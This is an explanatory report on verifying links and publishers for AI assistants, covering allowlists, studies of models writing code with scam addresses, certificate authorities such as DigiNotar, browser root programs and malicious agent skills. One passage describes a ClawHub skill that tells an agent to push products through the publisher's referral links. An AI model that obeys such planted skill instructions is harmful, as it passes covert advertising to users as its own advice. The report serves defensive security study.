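*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough measure of how much a popularity list would cover. The researchers put 4,706 queries to Google and to five AI search systems in September 2025 and checked what share of the cited domains were among the million most visited websites. The share was 89% for Google's ordinary results, 85% for the AI Overviews that Google shows above them, and 81% for OpenAI's GPT-4o with a search tool.

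At 81% coverage, an allowlist would flag about 3,900 good links in Netcraft's sample, and fewer than one warning in 60 would be correct. This estimate probably overstates the false alarms. Assistants cite some sites repeatedly, so coverage should be higher when counted by link than by domain. Questions about a big bank's login page also lead to popular sites more often than the general queries in this test do.

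*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that AI search engines cite a narrow set of domains very often, led by Wikipedia, and many others only once or a few times. A list of a few thousand entries would therefore be easy to compile and would cover a good part of the links. But whether warnings are mostly true depends on the last few percent of links, and covering those would take an enormous number of entries for sites that hardly anyone checks.

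AI search also seems to draw more on those little-known sites than ordinary search does. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared the sources behind 11,500 queries and found that AI Overviews and Gemini were significantly less likely than Google's ordinary results to use popular websites.

According to *DomainHarvester* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2024), the sites missing from popularity rankings tend to be those of new businesses and services, and those that serve one region, especially outside the English-speaking world. In tests by Netcraft and Podqi, assistants also did worst on small brands and regional sites.

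An average can hide this. Suppose that 90% of the good links in the sample go to well-known organizations, which the list covers at 99%, and 10% go to small ones, which it covers at 59%. Overall coverage is still 95%, but about 850 of the 1,030 or so false alarms concern the small organizations. Users would see a warning on 41 of every 100 good links to small organizations, such as credit unions. Even if bad links were twice as common among small organizations as in the whole sample, only about 12 of some 860 warnings about them would be correct.

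Chiba and colleagues tried to fill the gap by following links. Their program starts from a set of trusted sites, collects the domains they link to, and repeats the crawl every week. It drops any domain whose name servers have changed, whose certificate has expired, or which has lost more than half of its incoming links. A machine-learning model then filters the rest. The resulting global list overlapped with six popularity rankings by only 4%, and a second list aimed at local sites overlapped by 0.1%, so the rankings leave out many plausible sites.

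But the program's caution also reduces coverage. A small firm that moves to a new hosting company may change its name servers and be dropped from the list, and a firm that no trusted site has linked to yet can't be listed. Someone also has to choose the trusted sites where the crawl starts.

### Asking the model or looking it up

An assistant's maker might try to avoid using a list by having the model judge each address. Mashood and Nabeel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* by asking two Gemini and two Claude models whether a given domain belonged to a given brand, using 36 of the brands that phishers imitate most. Some of the domains looked suspicious but were genuine, because companies often buy lookalikes to keep them away from criminals. Google, for example, owns google-web.com.

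Answering from memory, the models wrongly rejected between 74% and 92% of the brands' own domains. When they could look up registration data, they wrongly rejected between 20% and 33%. Web search alone did not reliably help, partly because the search tool often failed. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with both tools, recognized 1,203 of 1,498 genuine domains and wrongly accepted one of 1,795 others. An allowlist built from its answers would cover about 80% of the genuine domains, with almost no bad entries.

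The researchers compiled the test's correct answers largely from registration data, which favors a model that can look up the same data. But many of the genuine domains were defensive purchases that an assistant would have no reason to recommend, so coverage of real login pages might be higher than the test showed. The gap between memory and lookup is too wide for either factor to fully explain.

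The same question arises when assistants write software, because the code may contain addresses that the user never reads. In November 2024, a ChatGPT user asked for a script to buy cryptocurrency tokens on the trading platform pump.fun. The platform offered no official interface for this, and the script used the fake Solana interface that Netcraft later described. The script sent the user's private key, which controls the wallet, to the scammers, and about $2,500 was gone within 30 minutes.

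In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI models write code containing malicious addresses. They collected 28,570 pages that were still readable from two public databases of scam addresses. A model read each page and wrote ordinary programming requests that the page might seem to answer. Four models from 2024 then wrote code for about 265,000 such requests. Software checked every address in the code against three scam-detection services and counted it as malicious if any one of them listed it. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address.

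The team then gave seven models released in 2025 the 1,377 requests on which all four models had failed, having checked by hand that a developer might plausibly make each one. Between 12.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 47.3% (DeepSeek V3.1) of the requests produced malicious code. These rates are far higher than an ordinary programmer would see, because the test used only requests on which the four models had already failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro owed much of its low rate to refusing 40% of the requests. When it did write code, it did about as badly as GPT-5.

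Guardrails, the filters that developers place around a model to catch harmful text, caught almost nothing:

- NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails flagged between 0% and 0.7% of each model's malicious programs.
- OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of 3,452.
- Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 291 of the 3,452, or 8.43%, but it also flagged 88 of the 1,377 requests, about 6%.

These filters check wording for violence, threats, fraud and similar content. A tidy program that calls a scam address reads just like one that calls a real service, so its wording doesn't reveal the scam.

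Telling a model to check its own addresses worked better. The researchers gave GPT-4o a web search tool and told it to return only a warning if any address in its code was unsafe. The share of malicious programs fell from 50.04% to 29.41%. GPT-4o had originally failed on every request, and the researchers suspect the starting figure was lower this time because OpenAI had updated the model in the meantime. In the remaining cases, the search found nothing, the search found pages that did not identify the scam, or the model found the evidence and returned the code anyway.

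A direct lookup doesn't rely on the model's judgment. The software extracts each address, checks it against a list, and withholds the code if there is a match. Chen and colleagues consider this the necessary solution, but their experiment can't show how well it would work. They defined a malicious address as one that their three services listed, so a lookup in those services would have caught every case. In practice, it would miss any malicious address the services had not yet listed. The audit found 62 scam domains that were missing from the blocklist of MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, until the researchers reported them.

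They knew of no commercial model that ran such a lookup. The link check that OpenAI has since described for ChatGPT guards against data leaks, not scams. No major assistant is publicly known to check every link it shows against a list of the domains that companies own. If the four assistants in Netcraft's June 2026 test were using blocklists, those lists missed about 58 links.

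## Deciding who may vouch for an address

Before an assistant can check links against a list of companies' domains, someone has to say which company owns which domain. Browser makers have faced a version of this problem since 1995, when Netscape began encrypting connections and its browser needed a way to tell whose server it had reached. They chose to rely on certificate authorities (CAs), outside organizations that vouch for websites, and gave each browser a list of CAs to trust.

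### From the root to the site

A certificate for login.marlowquay.example, the imaginary bank's login page, contains that name, a public key, an expiry date and a CA's signature. The matching private key stays on the bank's server, which uses it at each connection to prove that the certificate is its own.

A browser usually has no record of the bank's certificate, so it follows a chain of signatures. The CA signs the bank's certificate with the key of an intermediate certificate, which it uses for daily work, and signs that certificate with its root key. The browser already has the root certificate in its root store, the list of CAs it trusts, so it can check both signatures and accept the bank's key.

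The intermediate keeps the root key out of daily use. Anyone who obtained a root key could make certificates for any site in the world, and a CA may use the same root key for ten years or more. According to Jxck (2026), in *eMudhra のインシデントは Web にとって何を意味するのか*, CA staff follow a written procedure in front of witnesses to generate the key inside tamper-resistant hardware that never releases it, and outside auditors review the CA's operations.

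*The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* (Zeltser, 2026) describes an original design that assumed certificate authorities wouldn't issue certificates fraudulently, browsers would honor revocations, and the list of trusted roots would stay stable. There was no public record of what each authority had issued, so outsiders had little way to test the first assumption.

### What a basic certificate proves

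Before signing a basic certificate, a CA checks that the applicant controls the domain. This is called domain control validation, and software usually does it in seconds:

1. The bank's server creates a pair of keys and asks the CA for a certificate for its name.
2. The CA sends back a random code.
3. The bank puts the code in a place that only the domain's controller should be able to change, such as a file at a fixed address on the site or a record in the domain's DNS.
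4. The CA fetches the file or looks up the record.
5. If the code is there, the CA signs the certificate.

The criminal who bought marlowquay-login.example can complete all five steps without lying, because he controls that domain. The CA has no reason to ask whether he is a bank. eSecurity Planet's *Suspected Phishing Sites Use Valid TLS Certificates to Mimic WhatsApp and Instagram* (2026) reports that Let's Encrypt, Google Trust Services and Amazon, all legitimate CAs, issued certificates on August 10, 2026, for domains that imitated WhatsApp and Instagram. None of them broke the rules for basic certificates.

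The proof also shows only who controlled the domain at the time of validation. If Marlow Quay sold its domain the next day, it would still have a working certificate for a name that now belonged to someone else.

Nearly all phishing pages now have certificates. *PhiShark2026* (Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues, 2026) collected certificate data from 95.4% of the 33,387 live phishing pages it visited between April and August 2026, and from 98.6% of 34,115 ordinary pages. It doesn't report how many of the certificates a browser would have accepted, so the share of pages with valid ones may be a little lower. Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2026 Phishing and Initial Access Report* (2026), which counts traffic seen by the security company's own systems, found that 95.2% of phishing activity in 2025 used encrypted connections.

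About 45% of the phishing pages in the *PhiShark2026* collection were on free hosting services. Phishers who use these services don't have to apply for a certificate, because the host's certificate covers its customers' pages. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2026* lists this among the reasons phishers like such services.

The details of a certificate help only a little in spotting malicious links. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates automatically, had signed 68.0% of the certificates on phishing sites with their own domains and 38.3% of those on comparable ordinary sites. In Netcraft's 2026 sample, 0.28% of the links were malicious. Learning that a certificate came from Let's Encrypt would raise the chance that the link is malicious to about 0.5%, so a warning based on the issuer would nearly always be false.

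A domain's age is more informative. Among sites with their own domains and a known registration date, 21.0% of the phishing domains were at most a week old, while 91.5% of the ordinary ones were more than five years old. But software that flagged only domains up to a week old would miss about four in five phishing domains. The ordinary sites came from a ranking of well-linked domains, so their domains are probably older than a typical small shop's.

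### DigiNotar

A browser checks that the certificate chain ends at some root on its list. By default it doesn't check which CA the site uses, so any trusted CA can vouch for any domain. Marlow Quay may choose its own CA carefully, but the safety of the bank's customers also depends on every other CA the browser trusts.

The Dutch CA DigiNotar showed in 2011 how much damage this could do. Founded in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries, it sold certificates for websites, for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and for Dutch government services. *Black Tulip* (2012), a report by the security firm Fox-IT to the Dutch interior ministry, reconstructs what happened.

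On June 17, 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers. The eight servers that issued certificates were in a separate part of the network that nobody could reach directly from the internet. The intruder tunneled through one machine after another and reached the certificate servers on July 1.

Signing a certificate at DigiNotar required a private key held in special hardware, which staff unlocked with a smartcard. The company could produce almost no records of when anyone had used the cards. But some servers had been signing routine lists automatically, which required a key that was already unlocked. On July 10 the intruder issued the first rogue certificate. Fox-IT eventually identified 531 and said that its list was incomplete.

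DigiNotar noticed the problem on July 19, when staff repaired a routine test that had stopped working. The test compared the certificates issued with the office's records, and they didn't match. The company revoked the rogue certificates it knew about, hired a security firm, and believed by the end of July that it had contained the problem.

It had missed a certificate for *.google.com, which covers addresses such as mail.google.com. In August somebody used the certificate to spy on people in Iran. The attacker most likely planted false answers in DNS servers, so that people who asked for a Google address reached the attacker's machine. Normally a browser would have warned them, but this machine could present a certificate from a CA that the browser trusted.

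Many browsers checked with DigiNotar's server that the certificate was still valid, and those requests came from 298,140 different internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Fox-IT calls this a very rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share an address and one person can use several.

On August 28 a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google help forum that Chrome was blocking the site. Google had built an extra check, called pinning, into Chrome for certificates on its own sites. Browsers without such a check would accept the certificate, since its signature was genuine.

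DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day and called in Fox-IT the day after. On September 1, on Fox-IT's advice, it in effect replaced a blocklist with an allowlist. When browsers checked certificates, its server now approved only those DigiNotar knew to be valid, which cut off any rogue ones still undiscovered.

That could not save DigiNotar. The issuing servers had stored their own logs, and the intruder had tampered with them, so a clean log could not rule out more rogue certificates, some of which might look the same as real ones. On September 3 the Dutch government withdrew its trust in the company, and most browser makers that hadn't already done so followed. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on September 20. Its legitimate customers, among them lawyers, notaries and ministries, lost their certificates. The tax administration kept using some of its DigiNotar certificates after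 adding safeguards, because it judged the remaining risk to be small.

### The chance that one authority fails

Suppose a browser trusts n authorities, and each has a probability p of failing badly in a given year. One authority gets through the year safely with probability 1−p. If failures are independent, all n get through with probability (1−p)^n, so the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1−p)^n.

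Any certificate authority (CA) can issue a certificate for any domain, so an attacker needs only one CA to fail. If each of 50 CAs independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails that year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Over five years it rises to about 92%.

The 1% is a plausible assumption. Zeltser's history lists problems with at least one certificate authority in about half the years from 2011 to 2026, though some were rule violations with no known victims.

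Real CAs are not equally careful either. If five of the 50 had a 5% chance of failing and the other 45 had 0.5%, the chance of at least one failing would be 38%, about the same as before. Dropping the five careless ones would cut it to 20%.

CA failures are also not independent. On one of DigiNotar's servers, Fox-IT found a signature that investigators had also found after a break-in at Comodo, another CA, in March 2011. The same intruder had apparently got into both companies within a few months.

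A new CA's root is missing from older devices, so the CA often asks an established one to sign its certificates as well. Jxck explains that the Indian CA eMudhra, whose weak keys came to light in October 2026, had such a signature from Sectigo, the successor to Comodo's certificate business. Software that removed only eMudhra from its list of trusted CAs could still accept the affected certificates because of Sectigo's signature.

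If failures tend to come together, the chance of at least one in a given year is lower than 39%, but the chance of several at once is higher. This would matter to a link registry that asked for two vouchers for each entry. With 50 independent authorities, at least two would fail in the same year about 9% of the time, compared with 39% for at least one. The second voucher would reduce the risk by less if an intruder broke into one authority after another.

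### Limiting who can vouch

CAs and browser makers have since added ways to reduce the number of authorities whose failure can hurt a particular site.

A CAA (certification authority authorization) record is a DNS entry in which a domain's holder names the CAs that may issue certificates for it. A CA must check for this record before issuing a certificate, and must refuse if the record names only other CAs. If Marlow Quay names one CA, a criminal can no longer get a certificate by exploiting sloppy validation software at one of the other 49.

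But the CA looks up the record, and the browser never sees the result. An intruder who controls the CA's servers, as one did at DigiNotar, can skip this step. The record is also optional, and someone who takes over the bank's DNS account can change it.

Another safeguard is the name constraint, which limits a CA's certificates to names with certain endings and is enforced by the browser itself. If DigiNotar's certificates had been valid only for names ending in .nl, a browser that applied the limit would have rejected the rogue one for google.com. If only ten of the 50 authorities could vouch for names ending in .com, the yearly chance that at least one of those ten fails would be about 10%.

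Limiting a CA to certain domain endings suits national or government CAs better than the largest commercial ones, whose customers use every ending. Many Dutch companies also use .com, so DigiNotar would have lost business under such a limit. A limit also doesn't protect the names inside it, so the Dutch ministries would have been no safer.

The third addresses a weakness in validation. When a CA fetches the code from the bank's site, an attacker who can divert internet traffic may send that request to their own machine, which supplies the right answer. CAs now have to repeat the check from several places and refuse the certificate if too few of the results agree. Diverting traffic close to one CA is much easier than diverting it everywhere. The repeated checks don't help if the attacker has taken over the domain's DNS records, because every location then gets the same false answer.

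None of these measures would stop the criminal with the lookalike domain, because he can name a CA in his own CAA record and pass validation from every location.

### Admission to tool and package registries

Assistants that write software or use outside tools depend on other registries, whose operators have made different choices about who may hold a name. These registries don't share the weakness that let DigiNotar vouch for Google, because each one controls its own names. Only npm can add a package to npm, for example. But a registry has to check its publishers well, because there is usually no second check.

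The official MCP Registry comes closest to domain validation. It lists servers, which are programs that offer tools to assistants through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). As of November 2026 the registry was still in preview. Every server's name begins with something its publisher has proved control of:

- A publisher who logs in with the GitHub account alice gets names beginning io.github.alice/.
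- The holder of example.com gets names beginning com.example, the domain written backwards. To prove control, the holder places a public key in the domain's DNS or in a file at a fixed address on the site, then signs in with the matching private key.

The project has had to tighten these rules. Any member of a GitHub organization could once publish under its name or overwrite what others had published there, but now only the organization's owners can. The registry doesn't follow redirects when it fetches the key file, so a redirect on a trusted site can't serve as proof. It also tries every valid key in the domain's DNS, so a company has to delete old keys to stop a former employee who kept a private key from publishing in its name.

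Like a basic certificate, this proves only that someone controls a domain name, so the owner of marlowquay-login.example could register a "Marlow Quay" payment tool under that domain.

ClawHub, the store for the AI agent OpenClaw, distributes skills and similar add-ons called plug-ins. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, the store's guide for authors, a plug-in's name can begin with an owner's name, as in @owner/package, and only people with access to that owner's account can publish it. The store withholds each release until it passes automated security checks. It forbids authors from labelling their own skills "official", "trusted" or "verified".

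Someone may already have claimed a company's name, so ClawHub's staff settle disputes by hand. OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* asks for public evidence, such as proof of a domain, a GitHub project's history or control of the same name on npm. The staff can transfer, rename or hide an entry, but promise nothing. A small project with no domain or trademark could have trouble proving its case.

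"Verified" can also mean less than a user might expect. GitHub verifies publishers on its app marketplace by confirming that it can contact the organization, that the organization uses two-step login, and that its domain is verified, but these checks don't cover the app's code.

Much of this evidence comes from one company, GitHub. The MCP Registry accepts GitHub logins, ClawHub accepts a GitHub project's history, and other skill stores list files that remain on GitHub. A serious failure at GitHub would affect many registries at once, so an assistant that consulted three of them might not be getting three independent checks.

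### Malicious entries in 2025 and 2026

In early 2026 ClawHub had few safeguards. Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills then in the store and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%, according to Underhill's *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (2026). Koi traced 335 of them to a single campaign. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by February 5 another team had counted at least 1,184 malicious skills and attributed them to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. The malicious skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

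The attackers needed one file and an account more than a week old to publish. They chose names that resembled popular skills and inflated their download counts and ratings. No skill store tied publications to a verified identity, so the attackers' 12 accounts looked like any other new accounts. A limit of 20 skills per new account would have held them to 240 skills, unless they opened more accounts, which required only a week's wait.

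ClawHub then added automated scanning. Unit 42 looked again between February and May and found five malicious skills that the store had not blocked, which ClawHub has since removed. One posed as a financial adviser and instructed the agent to fetch about 60 products from a server the publisher controlled, and always to recommend them through the publisher's referral links. The publisher could change those links at any time after the store's check, and the assistant would have passed them on to users as its own advice.

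Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary widely, mainly because scanners disagree. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report in *Context Matters* that ClawHub's own scanners flagged 46.8% of its skills, while those of two other stores flagged 23% and 6%. Of the 2,887 flagged cases where the team could also inspect the surrounding software project, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This check may be too lenient, because an attacker can build a convincing project around a bad skill, but most of the scanners' alarms were probably false.

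Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, scanned 6,309 skills from two stores in July and August 2026 and ran nearly all of them in an isolated test environment. AI models rated 206 malicious and 132 suspicious, together 5.4%, and 84% of the ratings stayed the same on a second scan. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were hacking tools published openly as such, which some stores might allow. The sample left out the most and least popular skills, so 5.4% isn't a rate for either store as a whole.

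Their results also suggest how far authors can vouch for their own work. Skill authors can list the tools a skill may use without asking the user each time. Only 770 of 6,061 skills had such a list, and 457 of those lists left out something the skill could do. The stores don't compare the lists with the skills' files.

A publisher can also lose a name after proving a right to it. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned GitHub projects that skill stores still pointed to and a stranger could have taken over. The projects supplied 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations. Similarly, if a listed company lets its domain expire, someone else can register it while the link registry still lists it.

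On npm, thieves have gained far more by stealing accounts. In September and November 2025, Shai-Hulud, a worm that copies itself from package to package, hit roughly 800 packages, according to SecurityWeek's *New ‘Sandworm_Mode’ Supply Chain Attack Hits NPM*. A variant, ChainDrop, began spreading on August 4, 2026, after an attacker compromised the account of a maintainer of popular packages. Microsoft counted more than 400 infected packages from unrelated publishers, and the security firm Aikido counted at least 868, according to CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages*.

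The worm steals the tokens programmers use to publish to npm, then uses them to release infected versions of those programmers' other packages. Each release therefore appears to come from the rightful publisher. A check on names can't catch this, and neither can an allowlist of well-known packages, because the infected ones are already on it.

ClawHub and other registries offer a partial defense called trusted publishing. The publisher names one automated process on GitHub that may release a package, and that process proves its identity each time, so there is no long-lived token to steal. However, Unit 42 reports that ChainDrop can also take temporary credentials from the memory of GitHub's running build machines.

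## Who governs the list of trusted authorities

A certificate authority (CA) can vouch for websites only while browser and operating-system makers trust it. Each of these makers has a root program, a team that decides which CAs its software will accept. DigiNotar, a CA, went out of business soon after those teams removed it. An AI assistant that checked links against outside authorities would similarly need someone to decide which authorities to trust and when to stop trusting them.

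### The root programs and their shared rules

Four root programs cover most of the web's users. Mozilla's list serves Firefox, and many Linux systems and programming tools copy it. Microsoft's serves Windows and the Edge browser, and Apple's serves iPhones and Macs. Chrome used the operating system's list until Google gave it its own in 2022. On iPhones it still uses Apple's, because Apple doesn't allow anything else.

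All four build on the Baseline Requirements, a set of rules for checking domains, issuing certificates and withdrawing faulty ones. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and browser makers, writes these rules and can change them only with two-thirds of the votes from CAs and a majority of those from browser makers. No member can exempt a CA from the rules (Chrome Root Program, 2026). But each root program, not the Forum, admits and removes CAs for its own software.

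This gives browser makers more power than the CAs. In 2019 the Forum's CAs voted down a proposal to limit new certificates to about 13 months. In early 2020 Apple announced that its devices would reject longer ones anyway, and CAs complied, since few customers would buy a certificate that iPhones rejected. CAs can still influence a root program's decisions. Google proposed removing every root after seven years, and according to the Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward, Together*, it settled on 15 years after the CAs objected.

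The Domain Name System has one list at the top instead of four. ICANN, a nonprofit in California, keeps the root zone, which records every ending, such as .com or .nl, and the organization that runs it. This work, called the IANA functions, includes guarding the key that protects the list, which staff use only in public ceremonies. Until 2016 the US government had to approve changes to the list. Now anyone who believes ICANN has harmed them by breaking its bylaws can take the case to an independent panel. At the end of February 2022, Ukraine's government asked ICANN to withdraw .ru, the Russian ending. ICANN refused because it did not consider punishing anyone part of its job.

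### Getting onto the list

A certificate authority (CA) that wants Chrome to trust its root certificate enters the certificate, its audit reports and its policies in the Common CA Database, which the root programs share. The Chrome Root Program's *Apply for Inclusion* explains that Google's team first checks whether the application is complete, then opens a public discussion, reviews the application in detail and decides. Google does not promise a timetable. Mozilla's *Root CA Lifecycles* says that getting onto the major lists usually takes two to three years.

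Google's main requirement is that the value of a CA's certificates to people who use Chrome must outweigh the risk of keeping them on the list. It measures value chiefly by how many certificates the CA issues, how many are live on the web and how often Chrome relies on them. Chrome Security's *Chrome Browser Update* (2025), a presentation to the CA/Browser Forum, applied this requirement to roots that issue only test certificates.

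A measure based on use favors large CAs. In September 2025, Unmitigated Risk (2025), a blog whose author once managed Microsoft's automatic root updates, published each CA's share of unexpired certificates. Let's Encrypt had 46.5%, DigiCert 22.2%, Sectigo 11.9%, Google 8.9%, GoDaddy 5.8% and Microsoft 3.5%. All the others shared the remaining 1.3%. Any CA that a browser trusts can vouch for any site in the world, so a small CA adds about as much risk as a large one and far less value.

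Google also limits risk by restricting the number and age of the roots it trusts. From September 2027, each CA may have at most two roots in Chrome. New applicants must have generated their root key within the past five years. A CA must normally tell Google at least 30 days before a sale, and Google can make the new owner apply again.

Mozilla's *Root Inclusion Considerations* gives more specific criteria for judging a CA's character. Mozilla should refuse or remove a CA if it reasonably suspects the CA has close ties to a company that distributes spyware or intercepts people's traffic, or if the CA hid the extent of a problem or kept repeating a mistake it claimed to have fixed. Other warning signs count only in combination, such as a P.O. box for an address, an inexperienced auditor, or ties to the government of a country with a poor score for internet freedom or corruption when the CA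 can't show that it has anti-corruption measures.

Mozilla requires that a CA be able to sign a contract with a US company and that it not be in a region where export rules forbid use of the shared database. US sanctions can therefore keep a CA out of Firefox, however well it works.

Neither Mozilla nor Google accepts a duty to explain why it turned a CA down.

### Audits and incident reports

Once a CA is on the list, outside auditors examine it every year, with no gaps between the periods audited. The CA chooses and pays its auditor. Unmitigated Risk argues that many of the auditors who certify European CAs are general IT auditors with little knowledge of certificates. It adds that a typical review covers only about 3% of the certificates issued, and that the CA picks the sample.

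Even an honest random sample of 3% often misses bad certificates. If ten of a CA's certificates are bad, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. If the CA issues ten bad certificates every year, the chance of catching at least one within five years is about 78%.

Root programs rely heavily on certificate authorities (CAs) to report their own mistakes. A CA must file every incident in Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker, however harmless it looks, and explain the cause and the fix. Anyone can read the report and ask questions. If the CA misses a deadline for withdrawing faulty certificates, it must file a second report about the delay.

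Many of these reports concern paperwork. In naveen.ml's *eMudhra: Delayed Publication of Issuing CA Certificates In CCADB* (2025), the Indian CA eMudhra reported that it had listed a certificate dated April 30, 2025, in the shared database two days late. That same month, eMudhra created the eight intermediate certificates whose private keys anyone could work out, and no outsider noticed until October 2026. The process is a good test of whether a CA takes rules seriously, which is some guide to the rest of its work, but it depends on somebody noticing the problem.

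The reports matter most when a root program decides whether to keep a CA. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) describes the habits that make root programs lose patience: naming a superficial cause ("we had a bug"), repeating old mistakes, and promising improvements that never arrive. Arguing during an incident that a rule is bad is also poorly received, because the CA agreed to the rule when it joined the program.

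### Symantec, Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

In January 2017, a researcher found that Symantec, then one of the world's largest certificate authorities, had issued improper certificates, including some for example.com without the domain holder's knowledge. Symantec had let outside firms approve certificates in its name and had supervised them badly. It counted 127 bad certificates, but Google's engineers said in March that at least 30,000 were in doubt because nobody could rely on the firms' checks.

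After months of argument, Google decided to reject Symantec's certificates in two steps. In April 2018 Chrome began rejecting those issued before June 2016, and in October 2018 it began rejecting the rest from Symantec's old systems. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert in 2017 for about $950 million and a stake of about 30% in DigiCert.

The plan broke unexpired certificates that owners had already paid for. Early in 2018 an engineer scanned the million most popular sites and found that about 100,000 would stop working in Chrome unless their owners acted. In October 2018 Mozilla postponed its own last step because more than 1% of the top million sites still used Symantec certificates.

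Entrust, a CA with many banks and governments among its customers, lost its place among the trusted authorities in 2024. It had issued thousands of certificates with errors and delayed withdrawing them, partly to spare its customers the trouble, though nobody had broken into its systems. Google cited years of compliance failures and unkept promises. Apple and Mozilla followed with cut-off dates in the same month as Google's. Entrust resold another CA's certificates, then sold its public certificate business to Sectigo in early 2025.

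In May 2025 Google announced that it would remove two smaller CAs, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gives the same grounds, a pattern of failures and no measurable progress after public incident reports. It names no single breach. Some of the affected certificates named Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan, as their issuer.

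| CA | Google announced | Chrome's cut-off | What Chrome rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | March 2017 (first proposal) | April and October 2018 | Existing certificates, in two stages |
| Entrust | June 27, 2024 | November 11, 2024 | New certificates only |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | May 30, 2025 | July 31, 2025 | New certificates only |

Google could shorten the notice because its new method let older certificates keep working until they expired. Certificates now carry timestamps from public logs, so Chrome can tell whether one was issued before the cut-off, in this case July 31, 2025. Certificates could last up to 398 days at the time, so an owner who renewed on the last day had until early September 2026 to find another CA. If an owner missed the news and renewed with Netlock in August 2025, Chrome would have shown visitors a full-page warning.

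Companies that use such certificates on their internal networks can set Chrome to keep trusting the CA. Removed CAs must keep following the rules until their old certificates expire. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) says that CAs that don't may be removed sooner or limited in the names they can vouch for.

Unmitigated Risk's *Another CA Fails the Turing Test?* counts one removal of a CA by a browser maker about every 1.25 years, or 0.8 a year. On a list of 50 CAs, each would have a 1.6% chance of removal per year, a little above the 1% that seemed plausible for serious failures. But most of the removed CAs hadn't let an attacker in, so the rate reflects how strict browser makers have become more than how often users were in danger.

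### Where the lists differ

When a software maker removes a CA, the removal applies only to that maker's software. Under Mozilla's schedule, Firefox will trust Netlock's root for websites until April 15, 2027, when the root reaches the age limit. Microsoft trusts well over a hundred CAs, including the Croatian CA Fina, which Chrome, Firefox and Safari don't accept. Another CA that only Microsoft trusted issued a certificate that was probably meant for intercepting traffic, a use every root program forbids. Unmitigated Risk blames Microsoft for keeping a broad list and doing too little to supervise it.

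The programs also act at different speeds, so after the discovery of eMudhra's weak keys, a user's safety depended partly on which browser they had. Firefox and Chrome blocked the certificates on October 17, 2026, Apple on October 19 and Microsoft on October 20, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026).

Outside the big four, some lists differ by country. Zotrus (2022), a Chinese company with its own browser, says that a CA accepted by another program isn't automatically accepted into its own. When sanctions cut Russian sites off from Western CAs in 2022, Russia set up a state CA that Russian browsers trust but the four large programs don't.

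In practice a site owner needs a CA that all four accept, because visitors use different browsers. Any one of the four can therefore end a CA's business with ordinary websites. Large CAs have some protection, since removing Let's Encrypt would eventually break nearly half the web, and Google would have to weigh that. But they still have to follow the browsers' rules. For example, DigiCert, the second-largest CA, told customers that Chrome would drop three of its roots on July 1, 2026, because DigiCert had also used them for purposes other than websites.

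Two of the four organizations that decide which CAs to trust, Google and Microsoft, also compete with those CAs. Together they issue about 12% of all certificates. A removed CA's customers may well switch to Google's CA, which is free. The published grounds for the removals don't suggest that Google acted to win customers, and Apple and Mozilla, which sell no website certificates, reached the same conclusion about Entrust. However, an excluded CA can't easily test Google's motives, because Google decides at its "sole discretion."

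### Article 45

The European Union has tried to move some of this power to public authorities. Its eIDAS regulation, a 2014 law on electronic identity and signatures, created the qualified website authentication certificate, or QWAC. A QWAC lists a site's domain and the name, address and any registration number of the organization behind it. Only a qualified provider can issue one. A supervisory body in the provider's country grants that status based on an audit and can withdraw it.

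Browsers gave QWACs no special treatment, so in 2021 the Commission proposed to make recognition compulsory. It argued that people should be able to see which company runs a site. European CAs agreed, and ESD (2023), a group of them, also complained that browser makers issue certificates too and so compete with the CAs they judge. ESD played down the protest against the law, noting that Mozilla was the only browser maker to sign a joint industry statement and that Firefox had 3% of the market.

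Google's *Qualified certificates with qualified risks* (2023) argued that Article 45 would make it harder for browsers to enforce security requirements and could hold back web security for decades. The *Industry Joint Statement on Article 45 in the EU eIDAS Regulation* (2023), which the open-source security group OpenSSF signed in support of Mozilla, warned of roots that don't meet established standards. Hundreds of scientists signed a separate letter.

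Their central worry was that any accepted CA can vouch for any website, as DigiNotar did for Google. *How does Article 45 enable the interception of web traffic?*, from the campaign site Last Chance for eIDAS, explains that each member state can designate providers, which browsers would then have to accept. A government with influence over one provider could then read traffic across the EU. EFF, a digital-rights group, objected that regulators would vet providers instead of browsers doing so, and that QWACs are neither free nor easy to automate. The Internet Society's *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet* (2023) called the draft ambiguous and noted that browsers' own requirements are stricter in some respects.

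If a law required adding 30 CAs to the earlier example's list of 50, the yearly chance that at least one fails badly would rise from 39% to 55%.

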